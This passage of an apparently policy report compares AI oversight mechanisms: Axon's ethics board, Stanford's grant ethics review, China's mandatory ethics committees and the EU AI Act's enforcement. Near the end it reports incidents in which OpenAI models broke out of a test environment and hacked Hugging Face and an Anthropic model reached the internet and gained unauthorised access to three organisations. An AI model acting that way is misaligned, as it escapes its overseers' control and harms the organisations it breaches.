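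According to a summary by the members who later resigned, published by the Policing Project, the majority took seriously both the chance of saving lives and Axon's willingness to accept safeguards, but did not trust some police agencies to enforce the rules. A literature review that the board commissioned had also found mixed evidence on how Tasers affect the overall use of force. The board drew up conditions in case Axon went ahead anyway: the weapon must never be autonomous, officers must first try to calm the situation, and a police agency must get authorisation from its legislature.

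On 2 June, about a week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones and station them in schools and other public places, with live camera surveillance. The board had never considered this use, and it had warned Axon for years against real-time surveillance. Members had pleaded with the company to hold back the announcement. Nine of the twelve resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had known their role was only advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they said, the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

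Axon halted the drone at about the same time as the resignations, MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported. The events were too close together to credit the halt to the resignations. Axon also faced plenty of other pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had cited the board's objections when it urged the public to ask Smith hard questions in an open session on Reddit.

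Axon remained interested in drones after the halt. The former board members noted that it was still promoting armed drones at its conference, and by September 2023 it had bought a military drone maker. In late 2022 Axon announced an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council to replace the board. The council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

### Stanford's condition on grants

US universities have review boards to protect people in experiments. Federal rules bar those boards from considering the long-range effects of applying research findings, and a project that only trains an algorithm may involve no human subjects. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe a panel they built at Stanford to fill the gap. They attached it to grants from a university AI institute because funding is one of the few things a university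 can withhold from AI researchers.

The review has five steps.

1. Applicants attach a statement of at least a page on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and on what they will do about them in the design. In early versions many applicants simply argued that the harm was unlikely, so the organisers made them name countermeasures.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
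3. At least two faculty members from different fields read each proposal, write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
4. Low-concern projects pass. The other teams have to answer the comments, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel sends its recommendation, and the institute releases the money.

The institute kept the final decision, as NIH did with the biology panels.

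In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It sent back 16 of them (39%), including all six for large grants and ten for seed grants. It eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and 23 of the 35 replied. Of those, 58% said the process had influenced their design, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those who had passed the first time would do so only if required. That last figure is a fair argument for making review compulsory.

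Interviews suggested a more modest effect. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change. One was considering rebuilding a smart-buildings project around privacy, one had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another had revised the project's approach to privacy and possible misuse. Six expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. Five reported no change, and one could not act on the panel's comments because data collection had already finished.

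The commitments also varied in strength. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them assuming a teacher would be in the room, and to test them with diverse groups of students. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. The panel asked what design features would prevent this. The team offered data protection for its own study and promised to discuss privacy in every paper it published. The panel accepted this answer, although discussing privacy in papers seems unlikely to restrain an employer.

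All of this is self-reported, and the people who ran the review designed the evaluation. Nobody measured how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and a few had applied for these grants because of the review. The panellists' comments are better evidence that the review added something, since in 26 of the 35 seed projects they raised risks the applicants had missed.

Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that gives the grants, reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic and realised that the tool could also help people design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned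 to the panel for help. The panel then began work on a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

### What separated the three

| | Google | Axon | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The company | The company at first, later the board as well | The review's organisers, from the faculty |
| Force of its advice | None | None | Recommendation to the funder |
| What it could see | Whatever Google chose to show it | Products in development, under limited secrecy | The full proposal and a statement of risks |
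| What it could publish | Google planned a summary | Its own reports, and comment on public products | Comments went to the researchers; the organisers published overall results |
| Cost of ignoring it | Bad publicity | Bad publicity and resignations | Delay or loss of the grant |

The last row explains most of the difference. At Google and Axon, the company receiving the advice also decided whether to take it. At Stanford, the researchers received the advice, but the institute controlled the funding. The panel's recommendation was no more binding on the institute than the Axon board's was on Axon, but the institute had no product to launch and had agreed to wait for the review.

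A frontier developer has no outside funder in that position. It could copy the arrangement internally, for example by withholding computing time from a project until a committee had finished reviewing it, but the same executives would control both the committee and the computers.

Axon's board found that it could change a product most easily before engineers had designed it. The Stanford panel reviews projects before they receive funding, which is early enough for most of them. Axon's board was involved early in the original drone project, but this did not help when the company changed the plan in a week.

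A company can give its board binding power by contract. Schuett and colleagues found only one that had, Meta, whose Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the board through a trust, several years in advance, so that it can't easily cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. A company that defied such a board would face only a claim for breach of contract, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept even that risk.

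### Ethics washing

Critics of these boards often accuse companies of ethics washing, or using a board or a set of principles to improve their reputation without changing their conduct. Google's council was well suited to this, since the company could have ignored every report. But the council damaged Google's reputation, and it closed before anyone could see whether Google would act on its advice.

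The charge only partly fits Axon. The departing members said that the company had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, which is better evidence of the board's influence than the promise on face recognition because Axon had an actual product to lose. They might have exaggerated the board's role, although by June 2022 they had little reason to make Axon look good. The public record could also understate what they achieved, because non-disclosure agreements stopped them from mentioning any product they may have talked Axon out of before it became public. But Axon overrode them on the armed drone, the most serious proposal known to have come before them.

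In its first year, Stanford's panel sent back 16 proposals, and some researchers made changes. This suggests that the panel was not a rubber stamp, even though it eventually approved every proposal.

Boards that have no power at all may also be worth having. Schuett and colleagues point out that members can publish their objections or resign, and that employees and shareholders may then take up the cause. Each of these makes a bad decision more damaging to the company. The Axon resignations are a good example, because the nine members who resigned knew the drone project in detail and could tell the public, as an outside critic could not, that the company had never shown them the version for schools.

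This threat is hard to use twice. After the nine members resigned, Axon could appoint a council with a narrower job, and when it returned to face recognition, the old board was no longer there to resign. A powerless board may also do some harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may check risks less thoroughly if they assume the board is doing it.

### Safety committees at frontier developers

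Frontier developers have mostly preferred committees of insiders. In 2023 Microsoft had one called AETHER, which advised its leaders, and DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee that played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. Employees can learn what a company is doing more easily than outsiders can, but management can also punish them more easily for unwelcome advice and can disband their committee at any time.

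OpenAI gave a committee of its board more formal power than Google or Axon gave their ethics boards. In September 2024 it announced that its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay the release of a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

No public record seems to show a safety committee at any frontier developer using such a power to delay a release. Anthropic's pauses in November 2026 are known because its chief executive announced them, describing them as the company's own decisions. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a committee has never objected or has objected in private and got its way.

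## China's mandatory ethics review committees

China requires many universities, hospitals and companies to have a committee that can refuse an AI project before it starts. A developer that begins work without a required approval can face penalties, whereas Google and Axon could ignore their voluntary boards. But each committee belongs to the organisation whose projects it reviews, and the government arranges a second review by outside experts only for some high-risk work.

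### The rules of 2023 and 2026

The system began with rules for all of science, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies published in October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The rules cover research on people and laboratory animals, and other work that may endanger health, the environment or public order. An organisation that works in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas.

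In 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments added rules specifically for AI. The rules are dated 20 March, took effect that day and became public in early April. They impose duties and provide for penalties, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a guideline. The 2023 rules apply to matters the AI rules do not cover. Both sets of rules are officially "trial" measures, though neither has an expiry date.

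The ministry published a draft for comment in August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final text differs from the draft in several ways.

| | Draft of August 2025 | Final text of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that have the duty under the 2023 rules |
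| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected uses |
| Privacy | No separate heading | One of six subjects of review |
| Outside service centres | No rule against reviewing and re-examining the same project | A centre may not do both |
| Laws named for penalties | One | Four |

AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, describes the changes it lists as minor. It does not list one change, which is that the rules no longer require applicants to raise misuse and abuse, though a committee can still ask about them. This is a serious loss for the review of frontier models, since much of the harm people fear from them would come from criminals using a model against its developer's wishes.

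The final text refers back to the 2023 rules, which require a committee only at organisations doing sensitive research. An organisation without a committee must still send any project that needs review to an outside centre. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with a full translation, describes the duty more broadly, saying that every university, research institution and company developing AI must set up a committee.

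### One project's route through review

Suppose a company in Wuhan plans to develop software that drives forklifts around a warehouse where people also work. The forklifts could injure someone, so the project head must apply to the company's ethics review committee.

The official Chinese text of the 2026 measures requires applicants to submit three things. The first is a plan that covers the project's aims, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users. The second is an assessment of the ethical risks, with an explanation of how the company will monitor them and respond to an emergency. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

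The 2023 rules require a committee to have at least seven members, including men and women and some people from outside the organisation. The AI rules also require the members to have, between them, expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a full review, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision, whether it is to approve or refuse the project. If five attend, four must agree. Outside advisers may give opinions but cannot vote.

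The committee examines six subjects:

- Human well-being: does the project have scientific or social value, and do the benefits justify the risks?
- Fairness: has the developer chosen its training data sensibly and taken steps against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", such as software that squeezes delivery drivers?
- Control and reliability: can the system cope with unusual conditions, and can users intervene?
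- Transparency: does the developer disclose what the system is for, how it works and what might go wrong?
- Traceability: do logs record enough about the data and the model to show who was responsible for a failure?
- Privacy: does the developer protect personal data when collecting, storing and using it?

Control would probably be the difficult subject for the forklifts. The company would have to show what happens when dust covers a camera, and whether a worker can stop a forklift.

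The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, or longer in complicated cases. It can approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but under the Chinese text the committee reviews the revised project again. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee makes a new decision within seven working days.

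A simplified procedure applies when the risks are no greater than those of daily life, when an approved plan changes only slightly, or when a follow-up review involves no major changes. Two members can handle such a case, but they can't reject it. If either objects, or they disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours. The 2023 rules forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

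Approved projects also undergo follow-up reviews, normally at least once a year. The project head must report any change in the risks, and the committee may suspend or end the work. A committee can therefore impose a moratorium on one project while the company's other work continues.

### Outside experts for listed work

The forklift software would probably need a second review, which the rules call expert re-examination. The government requires this for three kinds of AI research and development:

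1. systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
2. models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

All three are on the 2023 rules' list of seven, which also includes clinical studies of invasive brain implants and some work with human embryos.

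The company's own committee must first approve the project. The company then applies to the provincial authorities, or to the relevant national ministry if the central government owns the company. The authorities appoint a panel of at least five experts, none from the original committee. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on an opinion, which the authorities send to the company within 30 days. The committee then bases its final decision on that opinion. Listed projects normally have follow-up reviews at least every six months. In an emergency, the committee should finish its part within 36 hours.

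If nobody extends a deadline, the two reviews take at most 60 days, plus the time to prepare the applications. The second review is narrower than the first, because the panel judges whether the committee followed the rules and reached a reasonable opinion. Under the 2023 rules, the panel must consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development", so industrial policy could influence the result.

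Under the 2023 rules, the experts review only projects that the applicant's own committee decides belong on the list. The American P3CO panel had a similar weakness, since it depended on funders to refer projects.

The list also leaves out much of what worries people about frontier models, including AI that could break into computer networks or help someone design a pathogen, and it has no compute threshold. A developer could train a model with either ability and need only its own committee's approval, unless the model also fell into one of the three categories.

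### Centres, training and audit tools

The measures devote a chapter to helping organisations comply. Local authorities and national departments may set up ethics review and service centres within existing institutions. Other organisations can commission a centre to review and re-examine projects, train staff and give advice. Each centre needs full-time staff with the right skills and works under government supervision.

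The ban on a centre both reviewing and re-examining the same project removes one conflict of interest, but others remain. The rules do not stop a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application. A centre that depends on commissions also has some reason to avoid a reputation for refusing projects.

The centres matter most to small firms, which may not have seven suitable people for a committee. The measures promise these firms more support, and the industry ministry's explanation (2026) adds that this should lower their costs. Neither document gives a budget for the support. European governments also help companies comply with AI rules, although no European law requires a general ethics committee of this kind.

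The government also wants universities to train ethics specialists and the media to teach the public about AI ethics. It encourages organisations to share good datasets for ethics review and to build general tools for assessing and auditing risks. One such tool is Yijian 2.0, an AI system for ethics review that its developers launched in Shanghai in July 2026. China Central Television's report (2026) describes an earlier version for basic research and an extension to AI projects, mainly in medicine. Wang Guoyu, an expert on technology ethics, hopes that developing countries will use it too. Such a system could help an inexperienced committee notice a missing privacy plan, but it could also help applicants make inadequate forms look complete.

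### Algorithm filing, security assessments and penalties

Some AI services in China also face stricter controls. Companies may have to register details of their algorithms with the authorities (known as algorithm filing), obtain official approval, or undergo a security assessment.

A listed project always needs the committee's approval, but it may skip the expert panel if a filing, registration or approval scheme already makes ethical compliance a condition. The measures name three fields where this can happen: recommendation algorithms, generative AI services, and deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered media). The ministry presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Many of the chatbots and recommendation systems in the public opinion category could qualify, so the independent experts may review few of the projects that reach the most people.

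The measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs says that companies must. The measures allow a filing to replace the second review, but they do not make the first review a condition of filing.

China's rules for AI companions are an example of a stricter control. They have applied since July 2026 to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. According to a commentary from the University of Cologne, a provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service, when it makes major technical changes, and when it passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. An ethics committee should have reviewed the project before anyone built it.

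Penalties for breaking the 2023 ethics rules are hard to predict. Officials can punish an organisation for starting work without a required approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents or obstructing a review. They can also punish committee members for favouritism or neglect of duty. Serious cases can lead to civil or criminal liability.

The 2026 measures refer officials to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress for penalties, and set no fines of their own. Three of those four laws mainly concern networks and data, so it is unclear what a company would pay if it handled its data properly but never asked its committee for approval. The 2023 rules make each organisation primarily responsible for investigating its own violations.

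### Support for firms or a licence

Geopolitechs calls the procedure "quasi-administrative approval" and compares it with the regulation of medicines. The description is reasonable because the Chinese rules, like a licensing law, forbid covered work without approval. Reviewers can also withdraw approval later.

For most projects, the developer's own committee grants permission. A medicines regulator, by contrast, does not work for the drug company, and its staff do not lose their jobs if the company goes bankrupt. For unlisted work, the Chinese system is better described as a compulsory compliance programme in which an internal committee can veto projects.

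For listed work, ethics review comes much closer to a licence. The company cannot lawfully start without a favourable opinion from experts whom the authorities have chosen. Where algorithm filing replaces the panel, the company deals directly with a state regulator. The government could extend this stricter treatment to other AI work without a new law, because the industry and science ministries can change the list at any time. Adding training runs above a compute threshold would turn the system into something close to a licensing regime for frontier models.

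### Evidence since April 2026

In May the industry ministry announced a six-month pilot of AI ethics review in the provinces that host national zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) links the pilot to concern about algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. According to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), it requires companies and research institutions to carry out reviews.

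*MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* is the fullest account in English of the pilot programme by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It comes from SESEC, a European group that follows Chinese technical standards. Each province was to nominate one or two cities, which would help set up committees and centres. Provincial authorities would arrange at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects. The programme also aimed to produce more than five technical standards and a database of cases. The ministry planned to check progress monthly and reward successful regions with publicity, funding and favourable policies.

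Three expert reviews is a very low target for a province with hundreds of AI companies, though it may be sensible for a first trial. The rewards could also encourage cities to count committees and meetings, which are easier to report than the redesign of a harmful project.

By late August the industry ministry was reporting activity but no results. Vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that the ministry was organising several cities to carry out ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the ministry's research arm, said in the spring that it would explore opening a service centre. On 20 August it was still preparing the centre and planned to speed up the work before the end of the year, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review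 center as oversight expands* (2026).

In addition to requiring review committees, the government issued ethical guidelines in August for research on AI in medical imaging. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that they cover algorithm development, trials and clinical use. In November a national ethics body for emerging technologies opened at Fudan University in Shanghai. CGTN's *China forms new ethics body to guide emerging tech* (2026) describes it as a society of experts who will promote responsible innovation, a different role from the committees' review of projects.

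The pilot ended on 30 November, and the cities still had to submit their reports for evaluation. In early December there seemed to be no public figures for how many committees had formed under the AI rules, or how many projects they had reviewed or refused. No company appears to have announced that a committee made it change or abandon a project. Nobody outside the system can yet show that it has prevented any harm, though it is too early to call it a failure.

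### Independence, politics and reach

The committees' main weakness is their limited independence. The measures require each organisation to give its committee staff, offices and money, and to ensure that it can work independently. But the organisation controls all of these resources, and the 2023 rules do not specify how many members must come from outside. Members may not disclose technical secrets or other unpublished information without permission. A member who resigned over a secret project would therefore have to keep the details private, whereas the nine members who resigned from Axon's board could explain why in public. The rules do let anyone report a violation to the authorities.

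Committees file yearly reports through a government platform, where organisations must also register listed projects. The rules do not require committees to publish their decisions, so officials should learn much more than the public does. Officials who read the reports carefully could notice a committee that never refuses anything, but independent researchers would find such a committee much harder to identify.

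The reviews also serve political aims. CSET, summarising the 2025 draft, describes them as checking that technology does not endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". The final text refers more generally to public order, but systems that can mobilise public opinion remain on the high-risk list. Such systems can do damage, for example by spreading false rumours during an epidemic, but the category could also cover a tool that helps citizens organise against a local official. A refusal might therefore protect the public or shield the government from criticism, and the number of refusals alone would not show which.

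Even a committee free of pressure may lack the expertise to review a project. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says in Zhang's *AI与伦理* (2026) that the ability of China's ethics committees varies widely. He wants them to hire outside advisers when members lack the right expertise, and warns that researchers must follow the approved plan in practice, not just on paper. He is talking mainly about medicine, where ethics committees have had decades of practice. AI companies have less experience, and a 30-day limit gives a weak committee little time to learn.

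Despite these faults, the Chinese rules have an unusually wide reach. Unlike the conditions that NIH and Stanford attached to grants, they also bind private companies that take no public funds. They apply to research and development, whether or not the developer sells the result. In principle, a committee could therefore stop a dangerous model that a company meant to use only internally, which most release rules would not cover.

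Reviewing a project before it starts also lets the committee ask for different training data or a simpler design while changes are still easy to make. This helps less with a frontier model, because developers often discover what it can do only after pretraining. Follow-up reviews could help, but they take place every six or twelve months, and a company may train, use and replace a model within that time. The committee would have to rely on the project's leader to report a dangerous new ability promptly.

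## Training, sandboxes and codes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is mainly a compliance law. It entered into force in August 2024 and covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and organisations that use it there. Unlike China's rules, it does not require a committee's approval before a project starts. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed conditions for "high-risk" systems and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Most other software faces light rules or none.

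The Act does not stop or cap training. A developer that crosses the compute threshold of 10^25 operations needs no permission, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties to assess and reduce risks.

Eight bans have applied since February 2025. They include bans on social scoring, scraping face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work, with some exceptions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more from 2 December 2026, on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. Both apply to selling and using AI systems, and developers may still build models capable of producing such images. A company can also sell a general image generator if it has reasonable and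 adequate safeguards against this use, so even these bans work partly as compliance rules.

### Training staff in AI

Education is the least restrictive measure in the Act, since training employees does not limit what they may do. It is meant to help people use AI systems better by understanding them. For instance, a recruiter who knows that a screening tool can repeat past discrimination might question its rankings.

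Article 4 originally required companies that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. It set no exam or minimum number of hours. Since 27 July 2026, companies have only had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy and need not guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council explain that strict duties did not suit every company and were a burden on smaller ones. The Commission and national governments must now help with training and practical examples.

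*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the difference, because the old text already required only a company's best efforts. But a breach is now harder to prove, because a company whose staff plainly don't understand their tools can now point to the course it offered them.

The Act has a stricter training rule for high-risk systems. Organisations that use them must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendments postponed this duty until at least December 2027.

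### Whether compliance training changes conduct

No good study seems to have measured the effect of Article 4. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity and finance, and it is mixed.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment on more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation. Over eight months they sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who hadn't. Some employees also received a short lesson whenever they clicked on a bad link, and their failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained colleagues. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson.

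*Can Ethics Be Taught?* by Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) is more encouraging. In 2010 the US qualifying exam for investment advisers changed to give less weight to rules and ethics and more to technical material. The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct later. Advisers were not randomly assigned to a version, but which one they took depended largely on when they took the exam.

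The advisers had to learn the material to get a job, but the hospital staff could close the page without learning it. Article 4 is closer to the hospital's course because it doesn't require anyone to pass a test. An AI equivalent of the advisers' exam would be a personal licence for people in certain roles, such as those who oversee a system that allocates welfare payments. That could well be worth having, but it would be considerably more restrictive than Article 4.

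Training also does little to reduce the most serious risks from frontier models. Teaching office workers about AI cannot prevent a developer's model from escaping a test environment. Better training for the developer's own engineers might help, but Article 4 lets the company decide what that training covers.

### Sandboxes and the British evidence

A company enters one of the Act's regulatory sandboxes by agreeing a time-limited plan with a national authority. The plan may include tests of the company's system with real users. The authority advises on what the law requires and can halt the work if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report, which the company can use as evidence that its system complies. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it must still pay for any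 damage it causes. Small firms get priority and can normally take part for free.

Each EU country was supposed to have a sandbox by August 2026. The amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and let the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, set up its own sandbox for some systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that national officials were still comparing their early experience with sandboxes at a meeting in November.

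The best evidence on sandboxes comes from British finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016 and accepted 50 of 146 applications in its first two rounds. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that entered early with firms that entered later and with similar firms that never took part. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. The results are consistent with two explanations, that investors learned more about the firms and that the firms faced less regulatory cost and uncertainty.

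The comparison with later entrants addresses part of the selection problem, since the regulator had judged both groups worth admitting. It doesn't measure whether customers were safer. A sandbox could increase funding simply because investors see admission as an endorsement, and the firms might then sell bad products faster.

Some of the financial benefit should carry over to AI start-ups, especially those making medical or hiring tools whose buyers worry about the law. The effect may be smaller, because many of the British firms could not trade without the regulator's authorisation, while most AI products can be sold without such approval. Frontier developers have no trouble attracting investors, and they are unlikely to learn much about their own models from a national sandbox with a handful of officials.

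The new timetable also weakens the scheme, because national sandboxes need not open until four months before the first high-risk duties begin. If a sandbox opened at that deadline, a start-up joining it would have little time to test a product, receive a report and correct its design.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first includes systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. The second includes AI systems that are products already subject to safety law, or safety components of such products, which include medical devices and lifts.

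Before selling software that ranks job applicants, a company must identify the software's risks, check its data for errors and bias, document how it works, and make it keep logs. The company must also design the software so that a person can oversee and override it, test its accuracy and security, and maintain a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing and correction. The company then checks its own work against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the EU's CE mark and registers the system in a public database.

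The company that makes the hiring software can certify it without an outside inspection before putting it on sale, and the same is true for most of the listed sensitive uses. Among those uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a government has approved. Many products in the second group already need such an assessment under their own safety laws. When a company certifies its own product, a regulator can object only afterwards, by ordering the company to correct or withdraw it. This is weaker than the approval scheme in *Certified Safe*, where a regulator decides before release.

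Technical standards were supposed to make the assessment much easier, because a company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. But the standards and many of the national authorities were late. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that these delays made the burden "heavier than expected", and gave them as a reason for postponing the duties.

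### The 2025 Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission invited independent experts to draft a code explaining how to meet them. It appeared in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. The developer then examines each model for risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It tests the model, normally with some help from outside evaluators, and uses criteria it set in advance to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release and must report serious incidents afterwards.

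The Code includes a conditional pause. The developer promises that if the risks are not acceptable, it will not go ahead until it has reduced them. But the developer writes and applies the criteria, so the pause depends on its willingness to judge its own model's risks unacceptable.

More than 20 companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

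A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act and must show some other way of complying. The European Parliament and Council note that the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so signing doesn't prove compliance. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU through a formal act.

It's hard to tell what the Code changed inside the big developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before it existed. The clearest change is that a regulator now receives their reports, though it's less clear whether it can check them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They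 want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The amendments postponed the high-risk rules but left the general-purpose model rules in place.

| Measure | Original date | Position after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | In force |
| Staff training | February 2025 | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
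| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | In force; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | In force |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | In force; systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 |
| Two bans on sexual images | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
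| National sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool will have to rely for 16 months longer than planned on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data. Those laws can help her after she is rejected, but the AI Act does not yet require anyone to check the tool before selling it. In the rough estimate for compliance measures, a postponed duty prevents no harm except where companies comply early.

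The delay will also continue past December 2027 for some products. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt from most of the rules until its design changes significantly, and the company may keep selling more copies of the same type and model. The European Parliament and Council set a final deadline of August 2030 only for systems intended for public authorities. A company therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the product safer.

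National enforcement was behind schedule too. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 whom to contact about enforcement. The deadline was August 2025.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, so a compliance law can lead to a ban on a single product. Italy had already blocked ChatGPT in 2023 under data protection law.

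The office began with modest resources. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, Associated Press, 2026) puts the office's new enforcement team at 38 people. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful, because employees often know about a dangerous test long before outsiders do.

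The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office now expected developers to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to be complying another way. It also asked developers of the most capable models about their extra duties.

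Two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer raised harder questions. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. One of Anthropic's models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the first incident from a company blog post.

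In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Office asked further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its safety practices.

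On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The AI Office has therefore used its power to request information, but it does not appear to have fined a model developer or ordered one to withdraw a model.

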